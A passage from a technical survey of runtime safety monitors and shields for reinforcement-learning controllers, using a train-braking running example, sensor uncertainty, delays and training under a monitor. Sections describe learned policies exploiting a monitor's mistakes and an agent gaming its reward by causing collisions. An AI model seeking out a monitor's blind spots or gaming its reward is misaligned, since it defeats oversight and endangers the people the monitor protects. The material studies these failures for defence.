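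The engineers prove the safety formula once, for all values of the bounds, so they don't have to prove it again while the train runs. They must also show that tightening the bounds never excludes a state that previously satisfied the invariant. Otherwise, new information could leave the train in a state that the shield no longer classifies as recoverable.

Suppose engineers measure the braking rate with a Gaussian error that has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², and they accept a one-in-a-million chance that their lower bound is wrong. After a single measurement, the bound has to be 0.95 m/s² below the measured value. Averaging n measurements shrinks this margin by a factor of √n, so 25 measurements reduce it to 0.19 m/s². Each such estimate uses part of a risk budget for the whole run, and the bounds stay fixed once the budget is used up.

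This calculation is valid only if nobody picks the measurements by their values. Suppose the brakes deliver 1.5 m/s², and a driver who wants to go faster takes 100 measurements and submits the 25 highest. Those 25 will average about 1.75 m/s². Subtracting 0.19 would then give the shield a lower bound of 1.56 m/s², which is higher than the true value.

Feng and colleagues rule this out by hiding the measured values from the agent. A separate *inference policy* decides which measurements to combine and how much of the budget to use, but it receives only the place and time of each measurement. The system also may not reuse a measurement in a later cycle, because the earlier result has influenced where the train is now, and the train's position could reveal something about the hidden value. Under these rules, the inference policy can be learned, because a bad choice makes the bounds looser than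 necessary but does not invalidate them.

Choosing how many measurements to average can be difficult. On a track of unknown slope, a measurement also gives information about nearby points, because the slope can change only by a limited amount per metre. Averaging many measurements reduces the noise but brings in more distant points, which give less information about the slope at the point being estimated. The learned inference policies used large batches when tracks were smooth and sensors noisy, and small ones when tracks were irregular and sensors precise. In both settings, they did at least as well as the best fixed rule.

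The table compares an agent without a shield, one with an adaptive shield, and one whose shield never updates its bounds. Neither shield allowed a crash in training or testing.

| Task | Crashes in training without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with the adaptive shield | Reward with the fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train hauling goods over one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
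| Train on irregular tracks, precise sensors | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on smooth tracks, noisy sensors | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The robot with the fixed shield never learned to cross the river because it could not tell where the bridge was. With the adaptive shield, it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The aircraft checked for signs that the intruder was also following collision avoidance rules, and flew a gentler manoeuvre if it was. Shielding added at most 15 per cent to the training time.

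The simulators in these experiments met the shields' assumptions, so the absence of crashes is evidence only that the method works when those assumptions hold. Real trains may not meet them. For example, the bounds on θ and φ can only tighten, so if the brakes measure well in the morning and get worse by the afternoon, the shield cannot allow for the change. An engineer who expects brakes to deteriorate has to include this in the model.

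### Testing every state that fits the observations

When sensors leave the state uncertain, the monitor can keep the set B of all states that fit its observations and past actions, and require the test to hold for each of them:

accept(B, a) ⇔ for every s in B and every w in W: f(s, a, w) ∈ R(β).

If the train's distance sensor is accurate to within 2 metres, a reading of 41 metres means the true distance is between 39 and 43 metres. The monitor must reject acceleration at 10 m/s because the train could not stop in time if the true distance were 39 metres.

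Earlier readings can make the set smaller. Suppose the sensor reads 61 metres at 10 m/s, so the true distance is between 59 and 63. After a second of acceleration, it must be between 48.5 and 52.5. If the sensor now reads 49, the true distance is also between 47 and 51, so it must be between 48.5 and 51. Accelerating again from 11 m/s requires 47.5 metres, so the monitor can accept, although it would have had to reject based on the latest reading alone.

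Mitsch and Platzer require an action to be safe for *every* true value near the reading, but they count the readings as plausible if *some* sequence of true values explains them. Checking a longer history of readings can reveal faults that build up gradually. Suppose a fault increases the error in the distance reading by one metre each second. A monitor that compares only two consecutive readings never detects the fault, because each reading may be off by 2 metres and the monitor therefore allows a discrepancy of up to 4. A monitor that keeps narrowing the set as above finds after five seconds that no true distance fits all the readings. By then, the error has exceeded the stated 2 metres since the third second, and the guarantee has not applied during that time because Mitsch and Platzer's theorems assume that sensors stay within their stated accuracy.

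For the train, full braking is right in every state in B, so the formula above is enough. In general, the fallback must also be a rule the system can follow without knowing which state it is in. In the earlier junction example, where one of two tracks was blocked, no such rule existed.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by treating the whole set B, called the *belief support*, as the state of the game. A set is *winning* if some policy that uses only the observations can keep the system safe from every state in it. The shield permits an action only if every set that could result is also winning. Any policy that takes only permitted actions is then safe.

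The shield does not need the probabilities of different outcomes. If it only has to avoid bad states, the model must include every transition that can occur, but it may also include some that cannot. If the shield must also keep a goal within reach, the model must include exactly the transitions that can occur, because otherwise the route to the goal could depend on one that exists only in the model. The main difficulty is the number of sets of states, since thirty states have about a billion subsets, although many of them may never arise.

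Carr and colleagues also gave agents the set B without a shield. This helped the agents learn, but they still took unsafe actions, because B only describes where the system might be, not what an action will lead to.

### Sensors that are occasionally wrong

A learned vision system can occasionally mistake almost any scene for any other. Any observation could then come from any state, so a monitor that has to allow for every possible state permits almost no actions. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore accounts for how often each mistake happens.

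One method uses labelled data to estimate, for each true state, the probability of each output of the vision system, with a confidence interval. At runtime, its shield keeps a set of *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the true state. It permits an action only if the probability that a shield with perfect perception would permit it is at least β under every belief in the set.

For example, suppose a camera reports whether a train is near the limit or far from it, and the train may accelerate only if it is far. Before the report, both are equally likely. The camera reports "far" in 90 to 95 per cent of cases when the train is far, and in 1 to 5 per cent when it is near. After a report of "far", the lowest probability of being far that is consistent with these intervals is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.05), or about 94.7 per cent, so a shield with β = 0.95 rejects acceleration. A shield that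 used the midpoint of each interval would calculate a probability of about 97 per cent and allow it.

A second report of "far" would raise the probability above 99 per cent, but only if errors in successive images are independent given the true state. Fog can cause the same error in every image. The model can allow for this only if the fog is part of the state.

Scarbro and Mangal estimate a separate error rate for each state because the policy affects which states occur. Suppose a camera is wrong in 1 per cent of images overall but in 20 per cent of those taken close to the limit. A driver who spends more time near the limit than the one who collected the data will face an error rate well above 1 per cent. *Conformal* methods choose a threshold that keeps errors below a set rate on data like those used for calibration. They lose this guarantee when a new policy changes how often each state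 occurs.

The new shield improved safety over earlier ones in four simulated tasks, including taxiing an aircraft by camera. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models, and the faster version, which samples beliefs instead of bounding them, has none. Shields of this kind can also leave the system stuck. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) found that a shield could improve safety in taxiing experiments, but that the aircraft sometimes reached states where the shield permitted no action.

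### Late observations and late actions

Gao and colleagues note that an action that was right when a robot chose it can be out of date when the robot executes it, because the world keeps moving while the robot senses and computes. Suppose the train's readings are one second old. The latest puts the train 55 metres from the limit at 10 m/s, but it has accelerated since. A monitor that treats the reading as current lets the driver accelerate again, because 55 metres is well above the required 40.75. The train is actually 44.5 metres from the limit at 11 m/s and needs 47.5 metres, so it passes the limit at about 3.5 m/s.

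This delay would not be a problem if the monitor corrected for it. The monitor can calculate the present state from the reading and the action the train has taken since, then apply the test to that state. The same method works for commands that take effect after a known delay, provided the monitor keeps track of those that have not yet taken effect. Delays become a problem when their length varies or when something else is moving.

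*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds shields for a road shared with other people. Its model lets a pedestrian move up to one metre in each half-second step. If observations are three steps old, the pedestrian may be up to three metres from where the sensors show them, and the shield must choose an action that is safe for every position within that distance. It must also store its last three actions, because the observations do not yet show their effects.

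In the worst case, the time to compute a shield that accounts for delay grows exponentially with the length of the delay. The algorithm therefore handles shorter delays first. If a state cannot be kept safe with a delay of one step, it cannot be kept safe with two, so the algorithm deletes it before moving on. For a car approaching pedestrians, the computation took 0.8 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps.

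Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the shields in a realistic driving simulator with a deliberately reckless driver. The longer the delay, the earlier the shield made the car brake. The car never hit another car or broke the rule for pedestrians, although rounding in the model sometimes led to states where the shield permitted no action. In a simpler test, a robot collected treasures in a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. The table gives averages for 2,000 steps.

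| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Interventions by the shield | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

The robot stayed safe by keeping further away from where it last saw the child, so it collected more than a third fewer treasures at the longest delay. When several corrections were possible, the shield chose states far from danger. Choosing states that could tolerate the longest delays worked about equally well but took more computation.

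The monitor also takes time to run. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that draws 200 candidate actions, estimates the safety of each, and picks the acceptable one closest to the proposed action. The paper lists the resulting delay as a limitation. When there is no time to compare candidates, the robot can directly execute the action from a separate safe policy and still perform its tasks acceptably. This helps only if the fallback runs on time, which it did not in SOTER's simulated crashes.

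### When the monitor and the policy share a fault

If the train's only distance sensor reads 2 metres too high, the driver proposes to accelerate because there seems to be enough room, and the monitor accepts the proposal based on the same reading. With separate sensors, an accident requires two errors at once. If each sensor gives a misleading reading in one decision in a thousand, independently of the other, both do so in one decision in a million, compared with one in a thousand for a shared sensor.

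The safety theorem assumes nothing about the driver, so the monitor's own sensor has to be good enough alone. But when a bound turns out to be wrong, a driver with independent information may still brake in time. A monitor can also read two distance sensors and use the smaller value, which is safe as long as at least one of them does not read too high.

A learned planner and its monitor can share a fault even when they are separate programs. In many robots, both work from the output of an *encoder*, a neural network that compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that shared representations and training data create *common-mode failures*, in which one fault defeats several components. Suppose the encoder produces the same numbers for a clear path and one with an obstacle. Then, as Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Measuring the Conservatism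 of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, no monitor that reads only those numbers can tell the two apart, however well it is trained.

Such a monitor must either accept some unsafe actions or reject the safe ones that look the same. Mootz and colleagues measure this problem by grouping recorded actions with similar encodings into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 30 out of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, a monitor that makes one decision per cell must reject at least those 30 to catch every unsafe action in the data.

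One study compared three designs on a navigation task with camera images: a monitor that uses the planner's encoder, one whose safety labels also help train that encoder, and one with its own encoder. The separate encoder had the smallest overlap. At the same permitted error rate, its monitor rejected the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. A second encoder can retain information that the first discards, but neither has any information about an obstacle outside the camera's view.

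### Policies that find the monitor's errors

Even a monitor with a separate sensor can fail more often than it did in tests, because the policy does not propose actions at random. A planner might compare 500 plans that each take the train past the limit but have an earlier predicted arrival than any safe plan. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of unsafe plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the 500 is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A planner that executes the fastest accepted plan will therefore almost always execute an unsafe one.

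A planner can exploit a monitor's errors without anyone intending it. It searches the accepted plans for high reward, and some of the plans with the highest reward are ones the monitor accepted by mistake. A policy that learns by trial and error can also come to exploit such errors, even if it never compares plans. For example, if the distance sensor reads too high on one stretch of track, braking late there earns more reward, and training reinforces it. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. The planner's search determines which of the model's predictions matter, and those may be the least accurate ones.

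A margin based on a true worst-case bound does not have this weakness. If the distance reading is never more than 2 metres too high, the driver cannot find a place where a 2-metre margin fails, however long it searches. A guarantee based on an error rate does have it, because the rate describes only the proposals in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues' conformal threshold, for example, keeps the chance of accepting an unsafe action below a chosen level only if the unsafe actions in use resemble those in the calibration data. Optimising the policy changes which actions it proposes, so engineers have to measure the monitor's errors again on the trained policy's proposals, and repeat this after each retraining.

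## Reinforcement learning under a monitor

A driver that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it knows what they will do, and on a real track some of them would send the train past the limit. A monitor that is active during training blocks those actions from the first attempt. It also changes the training data, because the driver sees the result of the replacement action instead of the one the monitor blocked.

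### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts monitored learning methods by how they alter the policy's action. *Masking*, which preemptive shields use, lets the policy choose only among permitted actions. *Replacement* swaps a forbidden action for a permitted one, either the fallback's or one drawn at random. *Projection*, which safety filters use, executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed.

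The train in the earlier example can choose any acceleration between −2 and 1 m/s², but at 35 metres and 10 m/s the permitted range is −2 to 0. As before, projection turns a proposal of 1 into 0, and replacement by the fallback turns it into −2. Random replacement picks any value in the permitted range. Masking can shrink the driver's whole range to fit the permitted one, so that a proposal of 1 becomes 0 and a proposal of −0.5 becomes −1, although −0.5 was already permitted.

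Masking is simpler when there are few actions. It sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a driver would accelerate with probability 0.6, hold the speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.1. If the monitor forbids acceleration, the probability of holding the speed rises to 0.75 and that of braking to 0.25. However, masking requires the monitor to identify all the permitted actions in advance, whereas replacement only requires it to check the proposed action and have one substitute ready.

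The method also determines which actions the learner gets to try. Projection concentrates them at the edge of the permitted range, replacement by the fallback concentrates them on the fallback's action, and random replacement spreads them evenly.

### Which action to record

After each step, the learning algorithm stores the state, an action, the reward and the next state. If the monitor intervened, the algorithm could store the proposed action, the executed one, or both. Krasowski and colleagues compare four rules: record the proposed action, record it with a penalty subtracted from the reward, record the executed action, or record both the executed action and the proposed action with its penalty.

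When the train with two actions is 30 metres from the limit and moving at 10 m/s, the monitor replaces acceleration with braking. Suppose braking leads to a total reward of 5, and acceleration would lead to −100 if the train executed it. The table shows the values a tabular learner ends up with. The last row uses the Neural Simplex architecture's method, which simulates the blocked action.

| What the learner records after an intervention | Learned value of accelerating | Learned value of braking |
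|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 5 | 5 |
| Proposed action with a penalty of 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Executed action | never updated | 5 |
| Executed action, and proposed action with a penalty of 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Executed action, and proposed action with its simulated result | −100 | 5 |

The first row is correct as long as the monitor stays, because the train brakes under either proposal. However, it is wrong by 105 points as a description of what acceleration does, and it gives the driver no reason to brake.

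Recording the executed action causes a different error. Suppose the value of accelerating starts at 8, perhaps because a neural network has generalised from places where acceleration is harmless. The driver keeps proposing to accelerate, but the monitor brakes each time, so no record corrects the 8. The error also spreads because Q-learning rates each state by its highest-valued action, so the state one second earlier gets a value of 8 instead of 5. Krasowski and colleagues describe the remedy when masking is used, which is to take the maximum only over permitted actions.

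Algorithms that adjust the policy directly can go wrong even without such a table. The simplest of them makes a recorded action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed, or less likely if the reward was negative. Suppose every run from this state earns a reward of −5, whatever the driver proposes. If the algorithm records proposals, the adjustments cancel out on average, as they should. If it records executed actions, every record pairs braking with −5, because the train always brakes here, and each record makes the policy less likely to choose braking.

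### When learning still converges

One way to analyse all this is to treat the monitor as part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the monitor executes when the policy proposes a in state s. The learner then faces a new Markov decision process with

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)),

where P gives the transition probabilities and r the reward. For the driver, this is a railway on which a request to accelerate near the limit makes the train brake. The process is an ordinary one, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary processes converges here too.

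*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy in the new process, run through the same monitor, earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one. The monitor leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best safe policy keeps its full reward. It also turns any policy the learner finds into a safe one, which cannot earn more than the best safe policy.

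The theorem requires the monitor to permit every action that keeps the system in the viability kernel. A monitor built on the gentle brakes does not meet this condition. Learning can still converge, but only to the best policy this monitor permits, which never accelerates when travelling at 10 m/s with less than 71 metres left. The monitor must also follow a fixed rule that depends only on the state and the proposed action. If it stores a plan, as Black-Box Simplex does, the plan must be part of the state. The theorem also assumes that the learning algorithm converges, which often has not been proved for large neural networks.

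Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and circling quickly inside a wall. Over five training runs per task, the monitored learners ended with at least as much reward as an unmonitored learner and one that limits expected violations. In the circling task, the version that simulates its fallback also learned faster, probably because it wasted less training on crashes.

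### Proposals with the same result

Projection can leave a learning algorithm with no indication of how to improve its policy, and a proof about the limit does not rule this out. At 35 metres and 10 m/s, the monitor changes proposed accelerations of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m/s² all to 0, so all three earn the same reward. Many algorithms for continuous actions improve the policy by following the slope of a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action. An accurate critic gives every proposal above 0 the same value here, so its slope is zero. If the best action is −0.5 and the driver currently proposes 0.6, the slope does not show that a lower proposal would be better.

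Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this *action aliasing* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare treating the projection as part of the environment with building it into the policy and differentiating through it. The second approach avoids the flat critic, but a small change to a forbidden proposal leaves the executed action at 0, so the derivative is zero and the learning signal still vanishes. In the first approach, an inaccurate critic may happen to slope the right way, but in the second, the derivative is zero regardless of the critic.

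The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action. With a weight of 1, if the policy proposes 0.6 and the monitor executes 0, the penalty is 0.36, and its slope steers the policy back towards the permitted range. In principle this does not lower the best achievable reward, because the policy can always propose the action that the monitor would have executed. However, a policy that adds random noise to its actions will still incur some penalties near the boundary, and may learn to stay further away than it needs to.

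Markgraf and colleagues trained deterministic policies on four simulated tasks. Without added penalties, treating the projection as part of the environment worked better on all but the simplest task, and several runs with the projection built into the policy never converged. With suitable penalties, building it into the policy worked as well or better on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. They also prove that the two designs produce identical updates for a class of algorithms with stochastic policies.

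### What controlled comparisons found

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, random replacement and projection on a pendulum and on a simulated drone that flies in a vertical plane. All three used the same precomputed invariant set, so only the correction differed. They trained agents with five learning algorithms, using ten random seeds for each.

None of the monitored learners violated safety, while the unmonitored ones still did after converging. Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed fewer interventions than projection. Recording the proposed action with a penalty worked best, and beat even the average of the unmonitored learners. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, especially with PPO, a popular algorithm that assumes its data come from its current policy. Both tasks reward the policy for settling at a safe resting point, so the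 results provide little evidence about tasks where the reward lies close to the danger.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, again with ten seeds per setup, to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They ran such a large study because they distrusted earlier ones. When they reran published comparisons with equal starting conditions and tuning, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared.

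Hamilton and colleagues also found that penalties help and that recording the executed action can ruin PPO training. In one version of the two-dimensional docking task, PPO policies trained on executed actions never docked, and the monitor intervened at almost every step. They suspect that the constant corrections left too little room for exploration. The mismatch between the recorded action and the policy may also have contributed.

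PPO gained more from a monitor than SAC did. SAC is designed to try unusual actions, so it loses more when a monitor blocks them. The docking results are weak evidence for this comparison, because the designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind. In the version above, SAC docked in at most 6 per cent of runs under any setup.

### Taking the monitor away

Hamilton and colleagues evaluated every trained policy with and without its monitor. The table gives the share of runs in which PPO policies docked. Each monitor either simulates the fallback or checks a formula for the recoverable set.

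| Task and monitor | Penalty for interventions | Docked with the monitor | Docked without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, simulation | no | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, simulation | yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | no | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions, simulation | yes | 89% | 92% |
| Two dimensions, formula | no | 85% | 83% |
| Two dimensions, formula | yes | 88% | 89% |

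Some policies clearly depended on the monitor. A penalty reduced this dependence but did not reliably prevent it. The random seed affected which policies became dependent.

A policy can also keep its performance but become unsafe when the monitor is removed, which the docking rates don't show. The policies in the row with 85 and 83 per cent docked about as often without the monitor as with it, but without it they broke a speed limit in 155 of 230 steps on average. Those trained with a penalty broke one in about 1 step out of 703.

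Hamilton and colleagues rank training methods by how well the policy performs without the monitor. The best method overall by that standard was to train without a monitor and penalise violations, which is acceptable in a simulator. This does not conflict with the theorem by Oh and colleagues, which concerns a policy that keeps its monitor. An engineer who wants to remove the monitor later needs separate evidence that the policy is safe without it.

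Removing the monitor from training can also lower performance. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next update, with long waits preferred. Training without the monitor and its penalty shortened the average wait by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84 on three tasks. The experiment removed both at once, so it does not show which of them had helped.

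### Monitors for image inputs

When a policy learns from camera images, the monitor has no direct measurements of distance and speed to put into a formula. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds an object detector, trained beforehand on artificial images made from one picture of each dangerous object and one background. The monitor applies a verified guard to the detected positions, as in Justified Speculative Control. The policy still gets the whole image, so nobody has to label the objects that matter only for the reward.

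The safety theorem assumes that every detected position is within a known distance ε of the true one. In four simple simulated environments, the monitored learner had no violations during training, while PPO had between 3,733 and 13,983. Rewards were about equal in three of the environments. In the fourth, a car-following task, the monitored learner earned 967 points and PPO earned 529.

In one environment, the learner could cheat by hitting obstacles, because each collision created new messes and it earned points for cleaning them up. The monitor blocked this because its rule against hitting obstacles did not depend on the reward. But a detector that misses an obstacle entirely breaks the assumption about ε, and there are far more chances for this to happen in real scenes than in these drawings.

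### Revel: verifying a new monitor as the policy learns

A fixed monitor may block actions that a good policy needs. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) presented Revel, which updates the monitor and fallback during training, in rounds of three steps. The fallback is a set of linear rules, one for each region of the state space, with a proved invariant set. As usual, the neural policy acts only if every possible next state lies in that set.

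1. Train a neural network to imitate the current fallback.
2. Improve the network by reinforcement learning, with the monitor active.
3. Build a new fallback that imitates the improved combination, by splitting regions and fitting a linear rule to each part. Accept only rules for which a verifier can prove an invariant set.

Revel has to verify only the linear rules, not the neural network. The safety proof therefore holds in every round, provided the hand-built worst-case model of the dynamics covers the real system. Because the monitor keeps changing, the convergence theorem for fixed monitors does not apply. Anderson and colleagues bound the average loss compared with the best policy made of linear rules, assuming among other things that the cost is a convex function of the policy. One term in the bound grows with how often the fallback acts, since the network learns nothing useful from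 those steps.

Revel outperformed the same method with a fixed monitor on four of ten benchmarks, two of them by a wide margin. This is direct evidence that blocking exploration can lower final performance. Two learners without worst-case guarantees violated safety on eight of the ten. On average, Revel spent 87 per cent of its time building new fallbacks. Clement and colleagues' certificate method of October 2026 also alternates training with proof, but it verifies a small neural network directly.

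### Learned switches and safety critics

Verification needs a model, but many systems have only a simulator or recorded data. One option is to learn when to switch to the fallback policy. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) trained a switch for a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the thrust and opens a parachute. At each step the switch chooses to continue or deploy, with a penalty of 1 for leaving the permitted airspace and α for deploying.

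These penalties determine what the switch learns. Suppose the drone could leave the airspace only in the next step, with probability p. The expected penalty is p for continuing and α for deploying, so the best switch deploys only if p is greater than α. With α = 0.05, it continues at a 4 per cent risk. The switch therefore trades safety against the mission, which the acceptance test does not allow. Lazarus and colleagues kept the switch a linear function of a few chosen features so that people could inspect and verify it. They report that it consistently outperformed a hand-designed switch. Miller and colleagues later trained switches in a similar way.

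Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) learns both the test and the fallback. A *safety critic* estimates the risk that an action leads to a violation, and a *recovery policy* trained to reduce that risk takes over when the estimate exceeds a threshold. During the critic's training, an action that causes a violation gets the value 1, and earlier actions get values based on the estimated risk of what follows.

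Learning algorithms usually discount later events. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a certain violation ten steps away counts as only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would allow the action that leads to it. RECREG, a recent successor to Recovery RL, counts all violations equally regardless of when they occur. Goodall and Belardinelli also give conditions for safety and convergence that they say Recovery RL lacked.

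The monitor also controls what data the critic learns from. If the critic wrongly rates a harmless action as dangerous, the monitor blocks it, and the critic gets no data that could correct the error. The monitor allows a dangerous action that the critic wrongly rates as harmless, so the data that corrects this error comes from an accident.

### Is an unverified critic a safety monitor?

A critic does the same job as a verified monitor, and can do it where no other method is available. Oh and colleagues used a learned value function to monitor a car with more than 40 observed variables, far too many for a grid. The car committed fewer violations during training with this monitor than with either comparison method.

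The objection to using an unverified critic as the monitor is that the safety proof relies on the monitor to make the untrusted policy harmless, and the critic is itself an untrusted network, often trained on the same data. As training increases the policy's reward, the policy can learn to take actions that the critic misjudges. Testing does not easily solve this problem, because a test covers only the version of the policy that was tested, and the policy keeps changing during training.

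Oh and colleagues also tested a monitor that simulates each recovery, as in model predictive shielding, with the same kind of learned fallback. It had no violations in any run, while the monitor that relied on the learned value alone had some. The learned fallback was enough because the simulator that checked it matched the car's environment exactly. When nothing checks the critic, "risk estimate" is a more accurate name than "safety monitor", which may lead people to assume a guarantee that nobody has proved.
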